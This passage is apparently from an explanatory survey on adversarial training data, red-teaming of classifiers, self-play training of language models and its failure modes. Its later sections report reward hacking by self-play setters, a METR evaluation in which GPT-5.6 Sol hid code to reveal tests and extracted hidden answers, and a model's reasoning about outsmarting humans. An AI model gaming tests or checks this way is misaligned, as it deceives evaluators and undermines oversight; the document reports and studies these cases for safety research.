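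A higher fooling rate also did not always mean better training data. In one version, workers had no model to fool but saw the hardest suggestions first. Their questions fooled the model 4.02% of the time, more than twice as often as those of unaided workers who were trying to fool it. But a model trained on their questions scored 54.3 on MRQA, compared with 58.8 for one trained on the unaided workers' questions.

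The first two rows of the table also bear on the dispute about adversarial training data. Kaushik and colleagues found that such data made models worse on tests from other sources, whereas here unaided adversarial writing raised the MRQA score by 6.8 points. The results may differ because fewer than 2% of these questions had fooled the model and other workers had checked them all. If so, trying to fool a model leads people to write better questions, and the harm comes from keeping only the questions that fooled it.

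### Measuring reliability by the time to the next failure

Time can also measure how reliable a model has become. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on systems for which even one failure might be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, they used a program that continues stories, with a classifier meant to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. They counted it as a failure when the classifier passed such a continuation as safe.

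The researchers trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts and attacked it in three stages. Contractors wrote examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and contractors then rewrote examples with a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested alternatives. After each stage, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They kept the total amount of training data constant by removing ordinary examples, so a larger dataset cannot explain the improvement.

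When set to block anything doubtful, the classifiers each missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in an ordinary test, and they blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations. That left too few misses for the test to detect any improvement, so the team measured how many minutes contractors needed, on average, to find a failure. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
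|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. The remaining failures were also less blatant and more often involved implied injuries. The time needed is a useful measure because it keeps changing even when the error rate on ordinary text is too small to estimate, and because it shows how long an attacker has to work.

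The time needed to find a failure depends heavily on the attacker, however. The tool alone cut it by more than a third, and a better tool or a more skilled contractor might cut it further. The final classifier was also trained on attacks like those used to test it, so the doubling may not apply to other kinds of attack. And a doubling in the time to find a failure doesn't mean that failures are half as common in ordinary use.

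### Machines that write the attacks

A generator can also work without a person choosing or editing its questions. Bartolo and the same five co-authors tried this before they built the assistants, in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). Their software selected passages, picked out possible answers, generated questions and then filtered or relabelled the results. This expanded a small set of adversarial questions written by people into a much larger training set.

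Training on the extra synthetic questions raised the F1 score on human-written adversarial questions by 3.7 points and improved results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. Crowdworkers then fooled the new model 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the synthetic questions. Machine-written questions can therefore protect a model against human attackers, although this generator was itself trained on human attacks. In the later study of assistants, unaided crowdworkers fooled the model only 1.86% of the time. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger model and stricter checking, so success rates from different studies are hard to compare.

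More recent language models can write hard problems without a collection of human attacks. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, begin with an easy problem and build on it. For mathematics, they take a school word problem and have a model add a step that depends on its answer. If the answer to the first problem is that Jack has 4 pens, the next step might be that Jill has three times as many, followed by a question about how many she has. The new text never states the number 4, so a solver has to work it out. Other models check each step, and the process repeats to build chains of up to eight steps.

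The team also discarded about three-quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them, could solve. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.4% on the problems that remained. The best of 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 65.4%. When the team simply asked a model to make existing problems harder, the new problems were easier to solve, and 34 of the 100 the team examined were ambiguous or had errors.

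As training material, the problems helped only slightly. The team had Llama 3.1 8B write about 10,000 by the same method and fine-tuned three small models on them. Llama's own score rose from 30% to 34.7%, and the other two models gained less than three points each. Both the generator and the method of making problems harder limit what such data can teach. People had decided in advance that longer chains of steps would be difficult, whereas a human adversary can notice an unexpected mistake and pursue it. (Self-play systems, in which models set problems for themselves during training, try to make this search automatic.)

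### The same task for people and a language model

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave humans and language models the same task of fooling a classifier trained to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones, which it did with 78% accuracy. The attackers had to rewrite a story so that the classifier changed its label, while keeping the meaning, the approximate length and natural, grammatical language. They had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each.

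The human attackers were paid online participants. The machine attacker was Llama 3.3, the most effective of three open-weight models the team tried, but much less capable than the strongest models of 2026. After exclusions, the study compared 223 human attacks with 278 by the model.

| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
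| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Neither attacker was better overall. Llama needed fewer tries on average to reach its best result (3.0 compared with 4.5), but people reduced the classifier's performance more. Before the attacks, the classifier had an 86% chance of rating a random true story as more truthful than a random invented one (guessing would give 50%). This fell to 77% after Llama's attacks and 59% after the human ones.

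People changed their stories in opposite ways depending on which verdict they wanted. Llama made larger changes, but they made a story look more truthful whichever verdict was the goal. Part of its success came from rewriting alone. When the team asked it only to paraphrase, 35.4% of the invented stories passed as true on the first try, compared with 53.8% when the team asked it to fool the classifier. A team that relied on Llama alone would have found a serious weakness, that invented stories could be rewritten to pass as true, but would have almost completely missed that true stories could be rewritten to look invented.

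### Valid labels, variety and transfer

An attack is of little use if its label is wrong, and the comparison between people and machines on this point has changed. Pfründer and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Mozes and colleagues, in which people and programs replaced words to try to fool a sentiment classifier. Many of the programs' attacks changed the meaning or broke the grammar. Among valid attacks, the two were about equally successful, but people found them more efficiently. In the 2026 study, independent raters found that the human rewrites fitted a summary of the original story less well than the originals did. Raters found no such drop for Llama's rewrites. For this reason, the team excluded the 70 lowest-rated human attacks and none of Llama's, though it dropped 52 of Llama's for being too short.

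Fluent writing does not guarantee a correct label, however. Ziegler and colleagues had other contractors label every excerpt in their training data, so the three kinds of attack can be compared on one task. These contractors confirmed an injury in 46% of the handwritten attacks, 62% of those written with the tool and only 21% of GPT-3's paraphrases. Some paraphrases probably inherited a wrong label from the original. Others may have lost the injury in rewording, and these would have been more likely to pass the filter, because the team kept only paraphrases that the classifier labelled safe. Patel and colleagues used models to check the problems, but they acknowledge that some are probably ambiguous or have wrong answers.

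People seem to use a wider variety of attacks than machines do, though nobody has compared the two on a common scale. In a sample of 100 human-written quiz questions, Wallace and colleagues found that 38% reworded familiar clues, 26% introduced new ones and 25% required several steps of reasoning. Some did more than one. The synthetic questions drew on patterns in earlier human attacks, and Patel and colleagues' mathematics problems all became harder in the same way.

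Whether an attack also works on other models seems to depend at least as much on which model it was written against as on who wrote it. The quiz writers' questions against the search-based system also hurt both neural networks in the study. One of these, which the writers never attacked, fell from 54.1% to 32.4% in the first round. Their questions against a neural network hardly affected the search-based system. The questions against the search-based system avoided names that the systems had seen with the same answer in training, which removed evidence that every system used. The neural network was also sensitive to small changes in phrasing that had little effect on the search-based system. The 2026 study had only one target, so it cannot show whether human or machine attacks transfer better.

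### Combining human and automated testers

Facebook AI Research and Redwood Research have both described combining human and machine attacks and training models on the results. Facebook used human attacks to train a generator, whose questions then helped train a stronger model. Crowdworkers later attacked a model trained this way, using suggestions from another generator. Redwood collected human attacks, used GPT-3 to paraphrase them, and then gave people a tool to help find more. This added roughly 18,900 excerpts to the training data, of which about two-thirds were machine paraphrases and only 8% were written by hand without the tool.

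In both cases, people supplied the first attacks and checked examples written later. This division of labour fits the evidence that people find a wider range of weaknesses and machines can easily produce many variations on each. It also seems to have worked at Redwood, where contractors took longer to find a failure in each successive classifier, including the one trained on the paraphrases.

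## The case for learning without people

Some researchers think that relying on people for examples and checks will hold AI systems back. They argue that human data is scarce, expensive and limited to what people know, while a system that acts and observes the results can produce new data for as long as it runs.

### The argument from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known statement of this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that language models have already used most of the good text people have written, and that the gains from imitating it are running out in mathematics, coding and science. A new theorem cannot appear in human data until someone has proved it. Imitation also passes on mistakes. They suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years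 ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits. To do better, it would have had to make predictions, test them in the world and revise its ideas.

Silver and Sutton make a similar point about human feedback. Someone who rates a cake recipe usually judges it by reading it, before anyone has baked the cake. They call this "human prejudgement" and argue that a model trained on it cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer rewards that measure what actually happened, such as costs, error rates or health measurements. Their proposal still leaves people a part in training, because people can report results instead of predicting them, for instance by saying whether the cake tasted good. A system that depended on such reports would not be fully autonomous.

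Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn over long stretches of experience instead of short conversations, and to act on their surroundings as well as talk. They also expect these systems to plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI existing human knowledge does not answer the field's deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

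Yang and colleagues make a more practical case in their overview of self-improvement. Each addition to a large labelled dataset costs more than the last, whereas a model can produce data around the clock. They also claim that on many specialised reasoning tasks, data from models is now at least as good as data from people. A model can get its data by selecting from existing text, by using tools and simulators, or by generating it from scratch. One example of selection is Craw4LLM, a program that chooses which web pages to fetch by predicting how useful each will be for training. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting 21% of the pages. This saves the labour of choosing text but still relies on pages that people wrote.

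RLHF can take a model past its raters' own abilities, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. This stops working when raters can no longer tell which of two answers is better. An automatic check can help beyond that point, but only if someone can write one, so the case for learning without people is much stronger for proofs and computer programs than for essays or advice.

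### AlphaGo Zero

The main precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). It started with only the rules and random play, whereas its predecessor AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had begun by imitating the moves of expert players. *LongZero* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason over long documents, traces today's research on learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero.

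For each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program used these estimates to look several moves ahead, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess. The team then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

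The team also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught one did, but within a day the self-taught network was playing better.

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules determine the winner exactly, games take little compute to play, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Most requests to a language model have no winner, but mathematics comes closer to Go because software can check a proof written in a formal language. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used such a checker to reach medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that Silver and Sutton see this result as the start of that era. By their account, though, AlphaProof saw about 100,000 formal proofs written by people before it generated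 100 million more.

### Learning from answers that software can check

For language models, verifiable rewards usually take the place of a game's result. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Developers collect questions with known answers, or programming tasks with tests.
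2. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its working.
3. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody grades the working.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's "advantage".
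5. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The two correct answers together count exactly as much as the six wrong ones. A correct answer has a stronger effect when it is rarer. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get an advantage of about +2.65, and the wrong ones would get about −0.38 each.

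If all eight answers to a question are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A question is therefore useful only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes gets it wrong, and which questions qualify changes as the model improves.

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, without first showing it worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers, code that passed its tests, and following the required format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. However, the pretrained model had been trained on a great deal of human reasoning,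 so R1-Zero's training probably strengthened behaviour that was already present to some degree.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, so DeepSeek went back to using human-curated examples for R1, the version meant for users. It first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of readable worked solutions, including some that R1-Zero had produced and people had cleaned up. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered its scores. Later stages added about 600,000 reasoning examples, selected from the model's own answers, and about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences.

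R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, but its training differed from R1-Zero's in too many ways to attribute the increase to the human-curated examples. R1-Zero does show that a model can get much better at finding correct answers without imitating worked solutions. Automatic checks did not teach it to write for a reader, because its reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the working.

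According to *LongZero*, verifiable rewards have since become the standard way to train models to reason. Zhao and colleagues point out that this method still needs people to collect questions and answers, and that suitable ones will get harder to find as models improve. They also argue that a system that had surpassed people might learn little from questions people wrote.

### Self-play between a problem setter and a solver

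In self-play, a model acting as the setter writes problems, and a model acting as the solver tries to answer them. The setter resembles the adversarial writers on Dynabench, who were paid to find examples that a model got wrong. But a setter rewarded only for the solver's failures could write impossible problems, so most systems reward it for problems the solver can sometimes solve.

In *Absolute Zero*, one model both sets and solves problems, and software checks its work by running Python code. For example, the model might write a program that sorts a list of numbers and returns the middle one, with the list 7, 2, 9 as its input.

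1. Python runs the program twice and records the output, 7. It rejects any program that crashes, uses software packages from a banned list or gives a different output the second time.
2. The solver sees part of the problem and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces 7 (any such list will do) or write a program that fits several examples. When it writes a program, it sees only half of the examples, and Python tests the program on the other half.
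3. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, while a wrong answer costs it half a point and a badly formatted one a full point.
4. The setter receives 1 minus the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or 0 if all of them succeed or all of them fail.
5. Training updates the model in both roles. The setter then sees some of the earlier problems, with instructions to write something different.

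Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside check as well. They start with two copies of a pretrained model, which they call the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, the Solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of the ten answers that match it, the Challenger receives

1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|,

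minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The reward cannot go below zero. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed. Chengsong Huang told VentureBeat that the main advantage is avoiding the work of finding, labelling and curating data.

At a success rate of 25%, the setter in *Absolute Zero* earns 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. The Challenger in *R-Zero* earns 1 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.5, before any penalty. The table shows how the two rewards change as problems get easier.

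| Share of attempts that count as correct | Setter's reward in *Absolute Zero* | Setter's reward in *R-Zero*, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

*Absolute Zero* gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost always gets wrong, which is reasonable because Python has already computed the right answer. In *R-Zero*, 25% means only that a quarter of the answers agreed, and the answer they agreed on may be wrong. When answers are that scattered, the question itself may also be ambiguous or impossible. It therefore makes sense for *R-Zero* to reward questions on which about half of the answers agree.

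In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give a model a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. For arithmetic and algebra, the most common of the solver's four answers counts as correct, and the setter receives a reward of 1 unless all four agree or all four differ. For programming, the setter writes five unit tests with each problem. The setter's problems became harder during training, from 563 + 247 − 189 near the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 by the 20th step. The solver answered 235 to the later problem because it dropped the fraction from the division (the exact answer is about 235.7). A majority vote cannot correct a mistake like this if most of the answers contain it.

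*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to open-ended instructions, which have no right answer to check. A ready-made reward model scores the responses, and the setter earns more when the scores are low. Play sometimes degenerated into nonsense, so Kuba and colleagues added a quality score, which the starting model assigns using a seven-point list of criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and the response helpful. Both roles earn more when the quality score is high, which discourages the setter from writing gibberish.

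### What self-play gained

The table gives each system's main result. The scores are percentages, except in the last row, which shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from.

| System | Starting model | Task | Before | After | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B Coder | Nine tests of coding and mathematics | 40.2 | 50.4 | Python, the three kinds of problem, the prompts and one trivial example program |
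| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven mathematics tests | 42.6 | 49.9 | The subject, the prompts and the rules for filtering questions |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 94.8 | The topic and hand-adjusted prompts |
| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Linear equations | 44.0 | 60.0 | The same |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | Programming problems from Codeforces | 32.0 | 39.1 | The same, plus a format for the unit tests |
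| Language Self-Play | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Following open-ended instructions | 33.3 (an even match) | 40.6 | The reward model, the quality criteria and the prompts |

All of the starting models had learned from human text. The Qwen and Llama models marked "Instruct" had also been post-trained to follow instructions, which gave them a further head start. The models are small by current standards, so it is uncertain how much a leading model would gain.

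In the tests reported in *Absolute Zero*, self-play came close to matching training on human-curated problems, and did better when it started from a model that was already good at code. The paper's claim that self-play beat human-curated data is based on a score of 50.4, against 48.6 for the best model trained on human-curated problems, which had used 57,000 of them, but the two models began from different versions of Qwen. When Zhao and colleagues started self-play from the same general model as that competitor, it scored 46.8. Self-play was also slightly behind on Llama, scoring 19.2 against 20.5 for training on human-curated problems. Models trained on human-curated mathematics problems usually did better at mathematics, too.

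The gains also grew with the size of the starting model. *Absolute Zero* gained 5.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen Coder, 10.2 with the 7-billion version and 13.2 with the 14-billion version. This trend suggests that the method becomes more useful as models improve, which favours the case for autonomy, but three sizes from one family are not much evidence.

*R-Zero* improved all four of its starting models at mathematics, by between 2.1 and 7.4 points, according to the tables in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The abstract of that version still reports older results for Qwen3-4B-Base, including a gain of 7.54 points in "general-domain reasoning", but the results on the project page show that this figure came from an average that included mathematics. Without mathematics, the gain in the published table is 4.8 points, which is still a real benefit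 for a system that had practised only mathematics. Scores began to fall with further rounds of training.

Some of the gains in *Self-Questioning Language Models* came from the solver learning to format its answers correctly. When Chen and colleagues rewarded it only for using the right format, its score on linear equations rose from 44.0% to 55.3%, about 70% of the full improvement. On multiplication, the format reward produced only about a fifth of the improvement. The reported scores are also each run's best test result over 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. Choosing the training step by its test score makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice.

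*Language Self-Play* did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, a set of instructions that an OpenAI model generated from a few human-written examples. The model trained on Alpaca won 40.9% of comparisons with the starting model. (Two equal models would each win a third and tie on the rest.) Running self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate to 43.1%. The gain was largest on conversational questions, but results got worse on another set of typical chatbot requests. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and a reward model scored the answers during training, so no person confirmed that the answers had improved. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model limits how good the trained model can get.

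### How much the setter has to learn

These studies also test whether training the setter helps, compared with training only the solver on questions from a setter left untrained. In *Absolute Zero*, starting from the general Qwen model, an untrained setter produced about 80% of the total gain. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, it produced about 90% of the gain on multiplication but only a third on programming. In *R-Zero*, the share ranged from about a quarter to two-thirds, depending on the starting model.

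Practice on self-made problems can therefore produce much of the improvement, and learning to target the solver's weaknesses adds a further gain that varies considerably in size. The variety of the questions also matters. Without the penalty for repeating questions, the *R-Zero* model's mathematics score was 3.3 points lower. Chen and colleagues found that questions written all at once before training were less varied than questions written one at a time, and that the model learned less arithmetic from them, even though the prompt had asked for a range of difficulty.

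Self-play can also complement human data. Huang and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on labelled examples did better if they had first been trained with *R-Zero*. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) combines the two during training by showing *R-Zero*'s Challenger a few human-written examples and giving the Solver some human-written problems as well.

Other researchers have extended self-play to new kinds of task. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that work with images and adds a third role that writes code to draw the pictures for each question. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains systems that search for information and reports that they match or exceed strong systems trained on human-curated questions. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the setter and solver for tasks with no automatic check, but it relies on pairs of better and worse answers prepared in advance.

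Models that rely less on human-written problems still need supervision, as Zhao and colleagues conclude. After training with their *Absolute Zero* method, a Llama model wrote in its reasoning that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but a program that checks only answers would not have detected the passage.

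### Automating the research as well

Researchers are also trying to automate the design of the training itself. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers do not want. On seven of the ten, their ideas worked better than those of 28 human researchers. This goes further than self-play, where people choose the method and the model supplies only problems and answers.

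According to the study, beating a person's idea is easier than beating the person, who would normally test the idea, see where it failed and revise it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that AI systems can find useful fixes for known failures than that they can replace the researchers who decide which failures matter.

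## Where self-generated training stalls or learns the wrong thing

Scores in *R-Zero* began to fall after more rounds of training, and other self-play systems have stalled similarly. A model can run out of things to learn from its own output, the training signal can reward wrong answers, and repeated training on its own output can make a model lose the rarer parts of what it knew. These failures can occur together, but they have different causes and remedies.

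### Running out of things to learn

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose "learnable information gain" as a measure of how much is new in each round of self-generated training. They fine-tune a small language model on the questions and answers from the previous round, then have it predict the text of both that round and the new one. Each token's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the small model gave it, so surprising text scores higher. The gain is the average score per token in the new round minus the average in the previous one.

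Suppose the small model typically gives tokens from the previous round a probability of 30% and tokens from the new round 22%. The costs are 1.20 and 1.51, so the gain is 0.31. If the new round only repeats old patterns, the two costs are equal and the gain is zero. For a small model that fitted the previous round perfectly, the gain would equal

KL(p_new ‖ p_old) + H(p_new) − H(p_old).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new text has moved from the old. H, the entropy, measures how varied the text is, so the gain can be negative if the model's output becomes less varied.

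The team ran six training methods for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems. With all six, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. The gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The stopping rule ends training when the gain has been below that threshold for two rounds in a row. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by four of the methods.

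| Method | Best score (round) | Score when the rule stops training (round) | Score after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 |
| *Absolute Zero* | 48.3 (9) | 47.2 (7) | 41.6 |
| *R-Zero* | 48.7 (9) | 47.9 (8) | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse, a variant of *R-Zero* | 49.9 (8) | 48.4 (7) | 45.5 |

Across all six methods, the rule gave an average score of 46.3, compared with 39.0 after 15 rounds. The average was slightly higher, at 47.0, when training ended once accuracy on a separate set of labelled problems stopped rising. The rule is therefore mainly useful when no such labelled set exists.

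The pattern in these results is more trustworthy than the scores. *R-Zero* solves 48.7% of MATH problems here but 79.4% in the paper's main comparison, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The name of their measure is also too generous. A round of random digits would be very hard to predict and would have a high gain, but a model could learn nothing from it.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found a similar stall in models trained repeatedly on a selection of their own answers. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved its score from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version improved from 37.1 to 40.3. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse, which the researchers attribute to errors building up in the self-generated labels.

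Wrong labels cannot fully explain the decline, because the basic loop in the table declined the most even though it counted an answer as correct only if it matched the true answer. The paper does not say how the team obtained true answers to questions that the model wrote. The loop's solutions also became more alike. When the model tried each problem eight times, the share it solved at least once fell from 75.4% at the peak to 55.6% in round 15. The average number of different correct solution paths per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

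Wang and colleagues argue that once the gain is used up, the model is in effect training to imitate its own most likely output. Their models also wrote answers at a "temperature" of 0.7, a setting that makes likely outputs even more likely. Suppose a model uses one correct method 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. At that temperature, it would use the first method 77% of the time. If it trained to match those answers exactly and repeated the process, the first method's share would pass 99% after five rounds. Every answer would be correct, but the model would have almost stopped using a method that some other problem might need. Real training does not match the samples so exactly, so the narrowing is slower.

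### How a closed loop can improve at all

There is a mathematical limit on what a model can gain from itself. Let X be the skill the model is supposed to acquire and P_t its parameters after t rounds. In a closed loop, whatever the model writes depends only on P_t and on random sampling, which has nothing to do with X. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that processing something cannot increase the information it contains about something else. Wang and colleagues conclude that

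I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the parameters reveal about the skill. No choice of training method can get round this as long as nothing enters from outside.

Yet self-play does raise scores at first. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, explain this by distinguishing between the information a model contains and the information it can use with limited computing power. For example, a setter can multiply the primes 61 and 83 to get 5,063, then give a solver the product to factor. The setter already has the answer, but the solver has to search for it, and training on the result may make the solver better at factoring. The computation adds no new facts about arithmetic, but it turns implicit information into information the model can use.

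The problems still have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the solver, and Liu and colleagues point out that setters often drift towards trivial ones. In *Absolute Zero*, for instance, the setter tended to write programs that simply returned their input. Liu and colleagues recommend improving the setter and the checker along with the solver, giving the model more parameters or computing time as training proceeds, and having it look for outside information.

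### When the majority is wrong

Systems such as *R-Zero* use the solver's most common answer as the answer key, and that answer may be wrong. Suppose the setter asks, "A shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?" The right answer is $100, but a common mistake is to add 20% to $80 and get $96. The solver answers ten times, and six of its answers are $96. The table shows each answer's advantage under GRPO, which favours answers with a positive advantage.

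| Answer | Times given | Advantage if the majority is the key | Advantage with the true key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96 (wrong) | 6 | +0.82 | −0.65 |
| $100 (right) | 3 | −1.22 | +1.53 |
| $64 (wrong) | 1 | −1.22 | −0.65 |

The same ten answers push the model in opposite directions depending on which answer the key marks as correct. *R-Zero*'s filter would keep the question, because six matching answers out of ten fall within the range it accepts. The setter would earn 0.8 out of 1 for the question, before any penalty for repetition. If training continues until all ten answers are $96, every advantage becomes zero and the question no longer pushes the model toward a different answer.

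More votes make the result worse when a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority of nine votes is right about 27% of the time, and a majority of 99 votes only about 2% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, more votes improve the result by the same amount. Majority voting therefore reinforces whichever answer the model already favours. This can raise the average score if the model is usually right, but it makes the model's consistent mistakes harder to correct.

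Chen and colleagues considered having the setter supply the answer, but saw no reason to trust that answer more than the solver's, since both come from the same model. For programming problems, they chose unit tests because checking a program is usually easier than writing one.

### Reward hacking by setters and solvers

When the setter also writes the unit tests, it can be rewarded for getting them wrong. In Chen and colleagues' system, the setter earns a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of the five tests. If the problem is easy and the solver's program is correct but one test is wrong, the program passes four tests and the setter earns the full reward because of its own mistake. Reinforcement learning will then make such mistakes more common. Ambiguous questions have the same effect under majority voting, since they split the solver's answers and make an easy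 problem look difficult. *Absolute Zero* avoids the fault of wrong tests because Python, not the setter, computes the right output.

There is some evidence that setters exploit their rewards. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Bailey and colleagues attribute the plateau of long self-play runs to a setter that hacked its reward.

Solvers can also exploit tests, even ones that people wrote carefully. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it wasn't supposed to see. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public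 model it had tested with the same basic setup.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 20, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting those attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR considers none of the three figures reliable.

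This was a test, not a training run, but if developers had used these tests as the reward without detecting the cheating, reinforcement learning would have made it more common. Penalising the cheating they detect only partly solves the problem, because it also favours cheating they do not detect. For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so visible, and might worry more about a future model that showed much less of it. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

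Tasks without an automatic check are even easier to exploit. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 examples designed to reveal whether a judge is misled by length, formatting or a confident tone. The models chose the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time on average, about as well as guessing. When given a list of criteria, they chose it 64% to 84% of the time. A solver trained against such judges could therefore raise its score by writing longer or more confident answers, much as a model can exploit a reward model trained on human choices.

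### Model collapse

Training on self-generated data can also go wrong without a reward. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, the output can become less varied until it no longer resembles the original data. They called this model collapse.

The simplest case is a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and its variance. Draw 100 numbers from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new Gaussian. Then draw 100 numbers from the new one and repeat. The calculated variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, the result is on average only 99/100 of the true variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance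 is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of the original. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull this average up, and in a typical run it falls to about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias from the average, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36%.

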